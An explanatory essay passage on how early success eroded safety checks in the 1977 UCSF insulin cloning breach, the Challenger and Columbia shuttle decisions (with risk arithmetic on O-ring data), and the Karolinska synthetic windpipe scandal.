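The team had produced clones containing rat DNA before anyone noticed the problem. Yi writes that after February 4 the team kept working with these clones and showed that one contained part of the insulin gene. They eventually destroyed the successful clones. At the press conference in May, Rutter and Goodman presented the repeated experiment and did not mention the first one.

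The story came out through gossip. A reporter phoned Boyer to ask whether UCSF had accidentally created a virus that nobody could kill. It had not, but the rumours led the university to investigate, and Wade's article followed. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported on October 5 that the researchers claimed to have destroyed the material as soon as they realised their mistake, but the dates in Yi's account contradict that.

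Rutter gathered information from colleagues before he went to the Senate hearing, and afterwards wrote to its chairman, Adlai Stevenson III, to complain about how the committee had treated him. Most scientists in the field opposed a law that Congress was considering to regulate the research. A Senate subcommittee also heard that bacteria had produced somatostatin, a human hormone, and the historian Sally Smith Hughes says the announcement was partly meant to calm fears about the technique.

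### Was it an honest mistake?

The main defence was that Ullrich had confused approval with certification. An account by Mary Betlach, Boyer's technician, makes this easy to believe. In her oral history, *Early Cloning and Recombinant DNA Technology at Herbert W. Boyer's UCSF Laboratory* (2002), she recalled that people kept phoning to ask whether they could use pBR322. She was often busy and told them it was approved. She knew that a plasmid needed both approval and certification, but she could see how a caller might take her answer as permission. She guessed that the team had used the plasmid by mistake, though she stressed that she had only hearsay to go on.

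Confusion of this kind can explain the first 19 days, but not the work between February 4 and March 3, when the scientists knew. The explanation may also be too generous to the laboratories, because some of the confusion may have come from scientists taking pride in not knowing the rules. The journalist Janet Hopson, who spent three months in Boyer's laboratory at the time, wrote that among the young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

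The scientists could also argue, more convincingly, that nobody was harmed. NIH certified the same plasmid in July. The team repeated the experiment with a plasmid that was apparently less safe, so following the rules may have slightly increased the risk. This makes the episode look less like a near miss than a skipped check that the plasmid would have passed. But Ullrich could not have known in January that the plasmid would be certified, and a laboratory that starts early because it expects a plasmid to pass will also start early with one that later fails.

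A more serious suspicion was that the repeat never took place as described. The team finished it only three weeks after NIH certified pMB9, and The Harvard Crimson noted that a group at Harvard was taking considerably longer over similar experiments. Betlach was not surprised by the speed. She said that the experiments were quick and that Ullrich had the materials and worked night and day. He had also just done the experiments once, so he knew which steps worked. The speed is therefore weak evidence of dishonesty and better evidence that the team badly wanted to be first.

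Outsiders could not easily settle the question, because the guidelines relied on laboratories to report on themselves. When The Harvard Crimson asked Everett Mendelsohn, a historian of science, how Harvard would prevent a similar breach, he said that it depended entirely on the scientists' self-regulation. At UCSF, self-regulation worked poorly even between friends. Betlach knew Ullrich well but never asked him whether he had destroyed the clones. When Rutter sent notices asking what people knew, she did not reply, because she felt she had only hearsay and did not want to add to the general paranoia.

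Early success probably helped to prolong the breach, but it did not cause it. When Ullrich began on January 16, he had no clones to protect, and a misunderstanding, made more likely by the race, is enough to explain the breach. By February 4 the team had clones that might contain the gene Harvard was also looking for, and stopping would have meant setting them aside without finding out whether they did.

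### Why Berg stopped and the San Francisco team carried on

The two cases differ most obviously in timing. Pollack reached Berg before anyone had put SV40 into a bacterium, so Berg had to give up only a plan. The San Francisco team learned of its breach after 19 days of work, when the clones were already growing. If someone had objected on January 15, Ullrich would have had to wait three months for pMB9, but by February 4 heeding the same objection meant throwing away what might be the most valuable bacteria in the building.

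Mertz is a partial counterexample. In 1972 she had the finished DNA and could have tried to clone it within days, but she sterilised it instead. However, she had made up her mind a year earlier, before the work became easy, and her professor and much of her field knew about the decision. That may be the best argument for settling such questions early, because it is much easier to keep a promise than to make one when the DNA is ready to use.

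Pollack's position outside Berg's laboratory also mattered. Berg could not dismiss him or hold back his promotion, but Watson could, and Pollack behaved differently towards the two men. At UCSF, the people close enough to know about the clones shared seminars, supplies and parties with the people who had made them. Yi names nobody who told the team to stop in February. As far as anyone has recorded, UCSF had a rule but nobody who objected as Pollack did, so the two cases do not quite compare an objection that worked with one that failed.

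Being an outsider was not enough by itself, though. Baggerly and Coombes were outsiders to the Duke laboratory and had much stronger evidence than Pollack, but the trials there went ahead. By then Duke had a famous paper to defend. Berg had published nothing that depended on putting SV40 into bacteria, so he could agree with Pollack without admitting a mistake.

Berg was also under less pressure. In 1971 hardly anyone else could have done the experiment, and no company was waiting for the result. By 1977 the technique was easy, several groups wanted the same gene, and everyone involved could see that insulin might be worth a great deal of money. David Martin, a UCSF microbiologist, complained to Wade that capitalism had damaged relations between people in the laboratory. With only two cases, nobody can separate the effect of this pressure from the effect of timing. Berg might well have hesitated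 longer before postponing his experiment if Harvard had been a few weeks behind him.

The breach gained the San Francisco team little. They still had to wait for pMB9, and doubts about the first clones later raised questions about their patent. Boyer saw how much trouble the rules could cause, and in February 1977 he arranged for chemists to build an insulin gene from scratch, which the guidelines allowed because it contained no unknown animal DNA. Genentech's bacteria were producing human insulin by September 1978, and *Human insulin from recombinant DNA technology* (1983) describes it as the first commercial health care product to come from the technique. NIH began to relax its guidelines in late 1978, as evidence accumulated that the risks were smaller than people had feared.

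## The space shuttle: past successes taken as proof of safety

Like NIH, NASA became less cautious with experience, in its case about the rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets. Many boosters had come back with burned seals, but the seals had never caused the loss of a shuttle in 24 flights. On the 25th flight, on January 28, 1986, a seal failed and the shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch. Its crew of seven died.

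The shuttle was an operating programme, not a research project with a first result. President Reagan had called it fully operational in July 1982, after four flights. But when engineers asked for a delay in 1986, a NASA manager cited the earlier safe flights to argue against it, much as other teams have cited a good trial or a working prototype.

### A joint that opened when it should have closed

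The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), often called the Rogers Commission, traced the loss of Challenger to a joint between the two lower segments of the right-hand booster. Each booster was a steel tube in four segments, packed with solid fuel. Morton Thiokol, a Utah company, made the segments, and crews stacked them at the launch site. Two rubber O-rings, each just over a quarter of an inch thick, ran around the tube at each of the three *field joints* between segments to keep the burning gas in. A similar joint sealed the nozzle.

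At ignition, the rising pressure was supposed to push the primary ring into the gap and seal it. The secondary ring was a backup. Putty inside the joint was meant to keep hot gas from reaching the rings.

The designers expected pressure to close the joint. But in a 1977 test, Thiokol filled a case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a burning motor, and the joint bent open by as much as 0.052 inches. To keep the joint sealed, an O-ring would have to spring outwards fast enough to follow the metal, and the secondary O-ring might lose contact completely.

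Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters, objected to the design of the booster joint before any shuttle had flown. Leon Ray wrote in 1977 that leaving the design unchanged would be unacceptable. He also drafted two memos that his colleague John Miller signed, one of which warned of hot gas leaks and catastrophic failure. The Commission found no reply to either memo. Past success cannot explain this first refusal to change the joint, since there had been no flights. Money explains more of it, as NASA had given Thiokol the contract because it was much cheaper, even though NASA's evaluators ranked it last of four bidders on design and development.

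### How burned seals became acceptable

Nobody at Thiokol or NASA had expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. When it did, they worked out how much damage a ring could survive and kept flying the shuttle.

| Flight | Damage that inspectors found | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd, November 1981 | A burn 0.053 inches deep in a primary ring | Nobody reported it at the headquarters review for the next flight |
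| 10th, February 1984 | Burns in two primary rings | Thiokol calculated that burns could be no deeper than 0.090 inches. A ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in a laboratory test, so NASA accepted the risk |
| 15th, January 1985, the coldest launch so far | Soot behind the primary rings of two field joints, and heat damage to a secondary ring | Thiokol called the condition undesirable but acceptable |
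| 17th, April 1985 | A primary ring in a nozzle joint had burned 0.171 inches deep and never sealed. The secondary ring held, but had also burned | Marshall imposed a launch constraint, then waived it |

The burn on the 17th flight was nearly twice the supposed maximum. Thiokol had calculated that maximum by assuming that the primary ring would seal. It did not, so gas kept flowing past and removed more rubber. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested that if the analysis was wrong for the nozzle joint, it was suspect for the field joints too. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, answered that an earlier leak check had used too little air pressure to reveal a bad ring, and that later checks used more. But the higher pressure also blew holes in the putty, which let hot gas through to the rubber. Mulloy and a Thiokol engineer both told the Commission that they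 had known about this.

A launch constraint meant that managers had to address the problem before every flight. Mulloy waived the constraint six times in a row, and the officials above him did not know it existed. In December 1985 Brian Russell, an engineer at Thiokol, asked for the problem to be closed, though his team was still looking for a repair. When Rogers asked him why, he said, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's tracking staff recorded the problem as closed on January 23, five days before the launch. Mulloy called this entry a mistake.

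The sociologist Diane Vaughan made this history her main example of *normalization of deviance* in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She found that the same sequence recurred. Inspectors discovered unexpected damage, and engineers and managers officially recognised a higher risk, studied the evidence, officially accepted the risk and launched. When the shuttle came back safely, the damage they had just accepted became the standard for judging the next flight, so nobody ever had to decide to take one large risk.

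Vaughan also described how the organisation's structure hid information from the people at the top. Thiokol's analysis of the cold flight of January 1985 was 18 pages long and mentioned temperature, but it had been cut to a one-page chart that left temperature out by the time it reached the headquarters review. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, compared NASA to someone playing Russian roulette, because it kept lowering its standards after each safe return.

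### The teleconference of January 27

On the afternoon before the launch, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the temperature in Florida would fall far below freezing overnight. They feared that cold rubber would be too stiff to follow the joint as it opened. The secondary ring was most likely to seal in the first 0.17 seconds after ignition. In bench tests in 1985, a ring at 100°F had stayed in contact with the moving metal, but one at 75°F had lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and one at 50°F had not regained it when the test ended after ten minutes.

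At about 8:45 p.m. Florida time, Thiokol in Utah, Marshall in Alabama and the Kennedy Space Center began a telephone conference. The Commission noted that no one had thought to invite a safety representative. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who had warned in a July 1985 memo that people could die if the seals failed, presented the main concerns. When someone asked him to quantify them, he said he couldn't. Since October, he and his colleague Arnold Thompson had been trying to get more data on how well the rings sprang back. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, then recommended against launching with the rings below 53°F, the coldest they had been on any flight.

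George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation, but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy said there was no temperature limit for the joints, and that Thiokol was proposing one on the eve of a launch after the shuttle had flown successfully "24 previous times". With a limit of 53°F, he added, NASA might have to wait until April. (He later doubted that people in Utah had heard the remark about April.)

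NASA officials said afterwards that they had not accepted the recommendation because the data "didn't hold together", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*. The objection had some basis. The 22nd flight had launched at 75°F, but gas still got past two primary rings, so cold was not the only cause. Thiokol had also fired motors on the ground with joints at 40, 45 and 49°F and found no damage, and a ring in a test rig had sealed at 30°F.

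These tests were weaker evidence than they seemed. Technicians had smoothed the putty before the ground firings, which removed the holes that caused burns, and the test rig was not a real joint. Boisjoly, who had inspected the hardware from both flights, said the cold flight had left much more soot than the warm one, and that the soot was as black as coal.

Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster program, asked for five minutes off the line to talk privately, but the discussion lasted about half an hour. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, said they had to make a management decision. Thompson put a pad in front of the managers and sketched the joint again, and Boisjoly showed them the photographs of the soot. Each stopped when he saw that he was not getting through. Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund, Kilminster and a fourth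 manager, Calvin Wiggins, made the final decision without polling the engineers. By Boisjoly's account, no engineer ever spoke in favor of launching.

The managers concluded that a primary ring could survive a burn three times as deep as the previous worst, and that the secondary ring would seal if the primary did not. Their own figures gave a margin of less than two and a half times, since rings had sealed in tests with up to 0.125 inches missing and the worst burn in a field joint had been 0.053 inches. A nozzle ring had burned past the 0.125-inch limit only nine months earlier. NASA had also officially stopped counting the secondary ring as a reliable backup in 1982.

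At about 11 p.m. Kilminster came back on the line and recommended launching. Stanley Reinartz, the shuttle project manager at Marshall, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. The NASA staff had not heard the argument in Utah, because Thiokol had muted its line. As in the experiments on conformity, people who still had doubts did not challenge a unanimous answer. Boisjoly kept quiet because he had made his case and believed managers had the right to overrule him. Ebeling, the Thiokol engineer who had called the first meeting that afternoon, said in 1996 that he should have done more, according to the Online Ethics Center.

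Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative in Florida, kept arguing for a delay. He told Mulloy and Reinartz that he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why he had approved a launch outside the conditions the motor was qualified for. Mulloy and Reinartz then phoned Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle programme, to discuss the ships that would recover the boosters, but they did not mention Thiokol's objection. Mulloy thought the objection was an issue for his own level of management and that his team had settled it.

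The Commission asked four senior officials, including Aldrich and the launch director, Gene Thomas, whether they had known about the objection. All four said no. Thomas said he would not have launched if he had known. William Lucas, the director of Marshall, heard at 5 a.m. that a concern had been raised and resolved. He did not pass this on, because he was not in the reporting chain for the launch.

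### Who had to prove what

Before a flight, the contractor normally had to convince NASA that its hardware was ready. Boisjoly testified that on January 27 the engineers instead had to prove beyond doubt that launching was unsafe. Lund, who had changed his recommendation, also said that Marshall had always made Thiokol defend its readiness to fly, but that evening his team found itself trying to prove that the motor would not work. He did not notice the reversal until several days later.

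People treated launching at any temperature as the normal case, so the burden of proof moved to the new proposal, a limit of 53°F. The engineers could not supply the evidence, partly because the tests they wanted had not been done.

Feynman pointed out that the engineers could not have proved that the seals would fail. The two boosters had six field joints, and five of them held during the launch, so a prediction that every joint would fail would have been wrong. No one could have offered more than a probability of failure, and even a modest one would have been enough reason to wait for a warmer day.

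### What 24 safe flights could show

Simple arithmetic would have shown that Mulloy's 24 flights were weak evidence of safety. If the chance of losing the shuttle is *p* on each flight, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is (1 − *p*)²⁴. Even with a loss rate of 4%, NASA would have had a 38% chance of 24 safe flights. Setting (1 − *p*)²⁴ equal to 0.05 gives the highest loss rate compatible with the record at 95% confidence, which is *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/24), or about 12%. The safe flights therefore did not rule out losing one shuttle in every nine launches.

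The 4% is realistic. Over the long run, a mature type of solid rocket motor failed catastrophically about once in 50 firings, according to *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure* by the Committee on Shuttle Criticality Review and Hazard Analysis Audit, part of a review for the National Research Council. The shuttle used two such motors, so about one flight in 25, or 4%, would have such a failure.

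Feynman found that some NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at one in 100,000, while working engineers tended to say about one in 100. Supporting the engineers' figure at 95% confidence would take about 300 flights without a loss, and supporting the managers' would take about 300,000. Will Willoughby, NASA's former head of reliability, says in IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) that "statistics don't count for anything."

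Even the 12% limit holds only if the next flight is like the earlier ones. Challenger's joints were at about 31°F, roughly 22 degrees colder than on any previous flight, so the record of earlier flights did not cover its conditions.

### Estimating the risk from the burned rings

Counting only lost shuttles also ignored the damage to the rings, which was the most useful information. On the night before the launch, people looking for an effect of temperature compared only the flights with damage. Those flights had launched at temperatures from 53 to 75°F, with no obvious pattern. Cherry, in *Challenger*, reprints a plot in which they form a rough U shape, and notes that people might have read it differently if a single warm flight had damaged one ring instead of two.

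The flights without damage show the pattern. Simonoff (1999) lists all 23 flights whose boosters NASA recovered. (The boosters from the fourth flight sank.)

| Joint temperature | Flights | Flights with damaged field joint rings |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 19 | 3 |

If the seven damaged flights had been spread at random among the 23, regardless of temperature, the four coldest would all have been damaged only about once in 250 times. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the cutoff for the coldest flights was chosen after seeing the results. But the engineers already had a physical reason to expect trouble in the cold.

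In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley estimated the risk using only data from before the accident. They found at least a 13% chance of a catastrophic field joint failure at 31°F, compared with at least 2% at 60°F. The Committee on Shuttle Criticality Review and Hazard Analysis Audit used a similar method, which breaks the failure into steps:

| Step | Estimated chance at 31°F | Basis |
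|---|---|---|
| Gas burns the primary ring | 95% | A curve fitted to the earlier flights |
| Gas gets past the burned ring | 29% | 7 of 24 burned rings |
| Gas burns the secondary ring | 29% | 2 of 7 cases |
| The secondary ring fails | Unknown | It had never happened |

The first three chances multiply to about 8%. If a burned secondary ring fails as often as gas gets past a burned primary one, each joint has about a 2.3% chance of failing. With six joints, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − (1 − 0.023)⁶, or 13%.

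This figure is very uncertain. The curve had to extend well below the temperature of any earlier flight, and the committee thought the 95% could be as low as 50%. Assuming a 25% chance for the last step, the committee gave a range of 1% to 12% for the whole flight. The analysts also knew which part had failed, so hindsight may have helped them choose what to calculate, though Boisjoly had pointed to the same joint beforehand. Even 1% was a thousand times the managers' figure of one in 100,000, and it would have justified waiting, since the delay would probably have been hours or days.

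### Does Vaughan excuse the managers?

*Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, summarises the Commission's verdict that managers knew or should have known about the danger and failed to prevent a predictable accident. Vaughan began with a similar view, but after years of interviews and archival work she rejected the idea that the managers had calculated the risk and gambled with seven lives to keep to a schedule. She argued that they had followed NASA's procedures, which provided for steps such as waivers. In her account, Marshall demanded hard numbers for every engineering argument, including the one made on January 27.

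Critics objected that Vaughan's explanation, in which everybody conformed, left nobody to blame. Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied industrial accidents, argued that she had attributed the launch to culture when it was a matter of power, with managers using their authority to overrule engineers. Vaughan replied that no one had knowingly broken a rule, and that explaining a decision is different from excusing it. She also placed much of the responsibility on politicians and NASA's leaders, who had set ambitious goals without providing enough money to meet them safely.

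Some rules were broken. The Commission found that NASA required launch constraints to be reported up to Aldrich's level, and that Marshall had not reported them. This doesn't refute Vaughan, because it doesn't show that Mulloy knew he was breaking a rule. McDonald and Mulloy even disagreed about whether the motor's lower limit of 40°F applied to the whole motor or only to the average temperature of its fuel.

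Vaughan's account explains the years before 1986 better than the night before the launch. Mulloy told the Commission that his reviews were meant to keep each flight within the range NASA had already tested. Lund's recommendation applied the same principle to temperature. If the group had only drifted into accepting familiar damage, a launch at 31°F should have alarmed them, because no shuttle had flown in such cold. Mulloy could point to the ground tests, but someone still had to overrule the engineers. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers did so, reversing their own position, to accommodate a major customer.

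Past success partly explains the disaster, because it made burned rings look tolerable and gave Mulloy an argument against a new limit. But cost had shaped the original design, and Thiokol's dependence on NASA helps explain why its managers gave way.

The two engineers who had argued hardest suffered for their testimony. Thiokol moved McDonald to a lesser job, then, after protests from the Commission and Congress, put him in charge of redesigning the joint. Boisjoly was shunned at work and left the company. In *NASA, Morton Thiokol Must Rethink Risk*, he complained that neither organisation had adequately reconsidered how it judged risk.

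### Columbia

On January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the shuttle Columbia during launch and hit its left wing. The wing failed when Columbia re-entered the atmosphere on February 1, and all seven astronauts died. People at NASA had worried about the heat shield for years. In 1988, the head of its mission-safety office and some astronauts told a visiting researcher that they were concerned about the tiles, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004).

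The design rules did not allow the tank to shed debris that could damage the shuttle, but foam had come off on many flights. In October 2002 a piece from the same part of the tank dented one of Atlantis's boosters, and NASA let the next shuttle fly before engineers had reported on the cause. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing Columbia's mission, wrote in an email during the flight that the reasoning for approving that earlier launch had been "lousy", but she still treated the foam strike on Columbia as a maintenance problem.

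Engineers tried three times to get photographs of the wing from military satellites or telescopes, but managers did not pursue the requests. Rodney Rocha, a NASA structural engineer, wrote an email calling the refusal wrong and close to irresponsible. He showed it to a colleague but never sent it to the managers, and later said he had not wanted to go over his superiors' heads. The accident investigators found that engineers again had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, and this time they needed the photographs to do so. The investigators also thought that another shuttle might have been able to rescue the crew if NASA had learned of the damage early enough.

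### What people learn from near misses

The burned seals and the strike on Atlantis were near misses that NASA recorded mainly as successes. In Dillon and Tinsley's experiment, people rated a project manager who had skipped a peer review and an investigation of a possible design flaw because time was short. The flaw then caused a problem on his unmanned spacecraft. In the near-miss version, the craft survived only because the sun happened to be in a favorable position, and in the failure version it was lost because the sun was not. He had made the same decisions in both versions, so the difference in his ratings reflected luck.

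The finding that people take more risks after a near miss comes partly from an experiment in which participants decided whether to keep driving a Mars rover as a dust storm approached. The experimenters had told them the odds of damage, so learning that the rover had survived earlier storms gave them little reason to think damage was less likely. NASA's managers were in a harder position because nobody had given them the odds. A safe flight was some evidence that the seals worked, but much weaker evidence than the managers thought.

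How people describe a near miss also affects how cautious they are afterwards. In later experiments by Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, people were less likely to insure a house that had escaped earlier hurricanes, unless the description drew attention to how close the house had come to being damaged. NASA could have described the 17th flight as evidence that the backup worked, because the secondary ring had held, or as a near disaster, because the primary ring had failed completely and only the backup had protected the crew.

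Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai looked for similar effects in a 2010 study of orbital rocket launches around the world since 1957. They compared how an organisation's past successes and failures related to its later failure rate. Organisations learned more from failures than from successes, and what they learned from failures lasted longer. They also learned more from large failures than from small ones.

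The study cannot show that success makes an organisation careless, because a failed launch usually brings an investigation, money for repairs and a pause in flights, any of which could reduce later failures. Even so, this possibility supports examining near misses as thoroughly as accidents, since organisations could investigate them before anyone dies. NASA launched another shuttle the month after the strike on Atlantis, but grounded the fleet for more than two years after the loss of Columbia.

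## Synthetic windpipes at the Karolinska Institute: early acclaim and punished objectors

The early success that the surgeon Paolo Macchiarini could point to was partly false, unlike the space shuttle's 24 safe flights before Challenger. Between 2011 and 2013, he implanted synthetic windpipes in three patients at Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm, all of whom have since died. Four doctors compared his published papers with the patients' records and reported him to the Karolinska Institute, the medical university that also employed him. The head of the institute cleared him. In 2018, under a new head, the institute found both Macchiarini and one of the doctors who had reported him guilty of misconduct over the windpipe papers.

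### The donor windpipe of 2008

In Barcelona in 2008, Macchiarini replaced part of Claudia Castillo's airway with a section of windpipe from a dead donor. His team had seeded it with her own stem cells, which were meant to take over from the donor's cells. The team reported in The Lancet that the graft gave her a working airway at once and still looked and behaved normally after four months. Sweden's national misconduct board later found that this claim was falsified, according to *Retraction* (2024), a notice withdrawing a review article that had relied on the claim.

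*Philosophy of Science Can Prevent Manslaughter* recounts that another surgeon, Pierre Delaere, objected in The Lancet in 2009 to the claim by Macchiarini's team that the graft could repair an airway without a blood supply. Nobody had ever seen so much tissue regrow without one. Delaere's argument rested on what surgeons already knew about grafts, so readers could weigh it without seeing Castillo's records.

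The institute recruited Macchiarini as a visiting professor in the autumn of 2010, and the hospital hired him as a senior surgeon. The hospital later commissioned an inquiry led by Kjell Asplund, a former head of Sweden's National Board of Health and Welfare. Its summary, Region Stockholm's *The Macchiarini case* (2016), describes how attention from the donor transplant made him attractive to an institute that wanted star researchers. People at his earlier hospitals in Italy, Germany and Spain had warned about his choice of patients for surgery and how hard he was to work with. The hospital asked for references very late and hired him despite the warnings, partly under pressure from the institute. His new colleagues had admired his technique in a trial operation, but the warnings were mainly about his judgement.

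### Why the donor transplants were weak evidence for plastic

By the time Macchiarini was setting up his transplant unit in Stockholm, some of his earlier patients were having problems, and Castillo's new windpipe had collapsed, according to The New York Review of Books. Macchiarini then proposed using a plastic windpipe instead of a donor's.

| | Donor windpipe | Synthetic windpipe |
|---|---|---|
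| Framework | A prepared windpipe from a dead person | A plastic tube |
| What the team added | The patient's stem cells | Cells from the patient's bone marrow, and drugs to stimulate growth |
| Earlier use in people | Barcelona in 2008 and London in 2010 | None |
| Animal evidence | Partly successful transplants between pigs | Other teams had grown windpipe lining on different synthetic materials |

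A donor windpipe has roughly the right shape and is made of tissue on which cells can live. A plastic one must also stay attached to living tissue, resist infection and hold its shape for years. Success with donor windpipes could not show that plastic would do any of this. Failure with them would have been more informative about plastic, because neither kind of graft had its own blood supply.

There were also very few cases. Even if both donor transplants had worked, two successes would not rule out a failure rate as high as 78% at the usual 5% significance level.

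Macchiarini's team used three different synthetic materials in four operations. One material was hard to sew, another was too stiff, and one of the windpipes collapsed. Asplund's team took the changes of material as a sign that nobody knew enough about the materials to use them in patients.

### The three patients

The first patient, Andemariam Beyene, was a 36-year-old student living in Iceland whose doctors suspected that a rare cancer of the windpipe had come back. Macchiarini operated on him in June 2011. Beyene returned to Iceland about a month later and finished his doctorate in 2012.

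In November 2011 The Lancet published a paper by Macchiarini and 27 co-authors that presented the operation as a proof of concept. That same month, Beyene's doctors sent him back to Stockholm because his breathing symptoms were getting worse. He had repeated infections and died in January 2014. The autopsy found that the synthetic windpipe had come loose and that no cancer remained.

The second patient, a 30-year-old American with windpipe cancer, had heard about Beyene's operation and asked for the same treatment. He received his synthetic windpipe in November 2011 and died suddenly the following March. Apparently nobody performed an autopsy, so doctors do not know whether the cancer or the transplant killed him.

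The third patient was a 22-year-old Turkish woman. Surgeons elsewhere had damaged her windpipe during an operation to stop her hands from sweating. She received one synthetic windpipe in the summer of 2012 and another in July 2013, after the first began to collapse. Her airways needed constant clearing, and surgeons had to remove her oesophagus. In 2016 she received organs from a human donor in the United States, where she died in March 2017.

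Macchiarini also operated in other countries, where about a dozen of his patients had similar outcomes, according to the organisation that represents three of the four doctors.

### The checks that were missing

Asplund's team tried to judge each decision by what people knew when they made it, to limit the effect of hindsight. It still found gaps in almost every kind of protection a patient would expect:

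- Nobody had tested the full combination of plastic, bone marrow cells and growth drugs in live animals. One of the four doctors, Oscar Simonson, implanted windpipes in rats after the Stockholm operations, with results that he and his colleagues called catastrophic.
- No ethics board reviewed the operations. Asplund's team thought a board would very probably have refused permission.
- The hospital had no permit from the Medical Products Agency, Sweden's drug regulator. Nordic Life Science reports that the agency complained to the police in April 2015.
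- The investigators found a signed consent form only for Beyene. Its wording did not allow him to understand the operation or decline it, and none of the patients had a chance to discuss the decision with an independent expert.
- Nobody analysed the risks beforehand or followed up the results systematically. The surgeons also gathered too little information about Beyene before they operated on the other two.

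Specialists met to discuss the first two patients but did not examine the scientific basis for the operation or its likely risks. Asplund's team found that these meetings gave Macchiarini support and made it less clear who was responsible. No such meeting took place before either of the third patient's transplants. Hospital staff mostly dealt with the authorities informally by phone, which left the rules open to different interpretations, much as Mary Betlach's phone calls did in San Francisco.

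### What the four doctors found

Thomas Fux was treating the third patient in intensive care. In 2013 he asked Simonson and two other colleagues, Karl-Henrik Grinnemo and Matthias Corbascio, to help him save her life. While looking for the cause of her complications, they began to compare the hospital's records with Macchiarini's papers.

All three of these colleagues co-authored at least one of the papers. Upworthy Science's *A Star Surgeon Left a Trail of Dead Patients* describes how Grinnemo became a co-author. He had watched Beyene's operation and closed the wound, but Beyene then moved to another hospital, so Grinnemo had little chance to follow his recovery. Two months later Macchiarini invited Grinnemo to write a report on Beyene's condition one month after surgery, a great opportunity for a junior researcher. Grinnemo based the report on the medical records, which described an infection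 in one lung but an otherwise good recovery.

The doctors' *Amendment to Formal Appeal* (2014), which drew on a closer reading of the records, says that a tissue sample taken during Beyene's operation showed no sign of cancer, and that they could find no later analysis of the windpipe Macchiarini had removed. He had also injured a major artery to the lung, which was blocked at the repair a week later. The Lancet paper described a sample of regrown windpipe lining from about the same time, but the doctors could not find it in the records.

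### How the hospital and the institute answered

The hospital had already acted on the patients' results. Its head of thoracic surgery stopped Macchiarini from operating once he understood what had happened, and in November 2013 the hospital ended his employment, despite pressure from the institute to keep him. The institute renewed his professorship from December 1. His department also approved his surgical work in Krasnodar, Russia, where the hospital had no authority over him.

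On February 21, 2014, Grinnemo described the patients' condition to Anders Hamsten, the institute's vice-chancellor, and told him that the papers misrepresented it. According to the doctors' account in Sjukhusläkaren, a magazine for Swedish hospital doctors, Hamsten answered that Macchiarini could keep operating abroad but would do only laboratory work in Stockholm.

The doctors then filed formal complaints. On June 24, Grinnemo, Corbascio and Simonson reported a paper on artificial oesophaguses in rats. On August 18, all four doctors reported six papers on windpipes, and they added further evidence on September 24.

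By the doctors' account, managers called them to repeated meetings, told them they could harm the institute's reputation and threatened them with dismissal. Someone also reported them to the police for breaching patient confidentiality. This account is one side's case, from *The Applicants' Observations on the Facts* (2024), which Centrum för rättvisa submitted to the European Court of Human Rights on behalf of Grinnemo, Simonson and Corbascio. Asplund's team partly supported it, finding that attention had first gone to whether the doctors had opened the records unlawfully, and that staff could see this as a repressive measure.

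### Gerdin's finding and the vice-chancellor's rejection

In November 2014 the institute asked Bengt Gerdin, a retired professor at Uppsala University, to examine the doctors' complaints. Centrum för rättvisa says the institute did so only after The New York Times reported them.

In *Statement of opinion on assignment ref. 2-2184/2014*, Gerdin (2015) used a narrow Swedish definition of misconduct, which covers false or distorted results that a researcher causes deliberately or through negligence. He asked to read the digital patient records with hospital staff present, but did not get permission and had to rely on paper copies. Macchiarini took almost three months to answer a request for his source data.

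On May 13, 2015, Gerdin concluded that Macchiarini was guilty of misconduct. Research Professional News' *Karolinska surgeon found guilty of misconduct* (2015) quotes Gerdin's phrase "systematic misrepresentation". The Swedish Research Council, a government funding body, stopped Macchiarini's grant payments in June.

Hamsten overruled Gerdin on August 28. According to Karolinska Institutet's timeline, *The Macchiarini case*, he decided that the research had fallen short of the institute's standards but was not misconduct. He cited new information that Macchiarini and his co-authors had sent in response to Gerdin, including a senior doctor's sworn statement that he had taken the missing tissue sample from Beyene a week after the operation. The four doctors still disputed this evidence.

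An accused researcher should be able to answer a report, and a good answer may justify changing the verdict. But Gerdin reviewed the new material later that year on his own initiative, which suggests that Hamsten had not asked him to, and told Hamsten in December that his conclusion stood. According to the four doctors, Hamsten had also signed the application to extend Macchiarini's professorship, so he was partly judging his own decision. In November 2015 the institute gave Macchiarini another year as a researcher.

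### The documentary and the inquiries

In January 2016 Swedish public television broadcast *Experimenten* ("The Experiments"), a three-part documentary that showed what had happened to the patients. *Vanity Fair* had just accused Macchiarini of lying on his CV, and the institute found several falsehoods in it. Hamsten resigned in February and said that he and his colleagues had probably been wrong about Macchiarini. The institute reopened the misconduct case and dismissed Macchiarini in March.

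Asplund reported on the hospital in August 2016. A week later the lawyer Sten Heckscher presented a separate inquiry into the institute. He found that the institute had broken proper procedure when it hired Macchiarini and when it extended his contract in 2013 and 2015. He also held it partly responsible for the operations and criticised its handling of the misconduct complaints.

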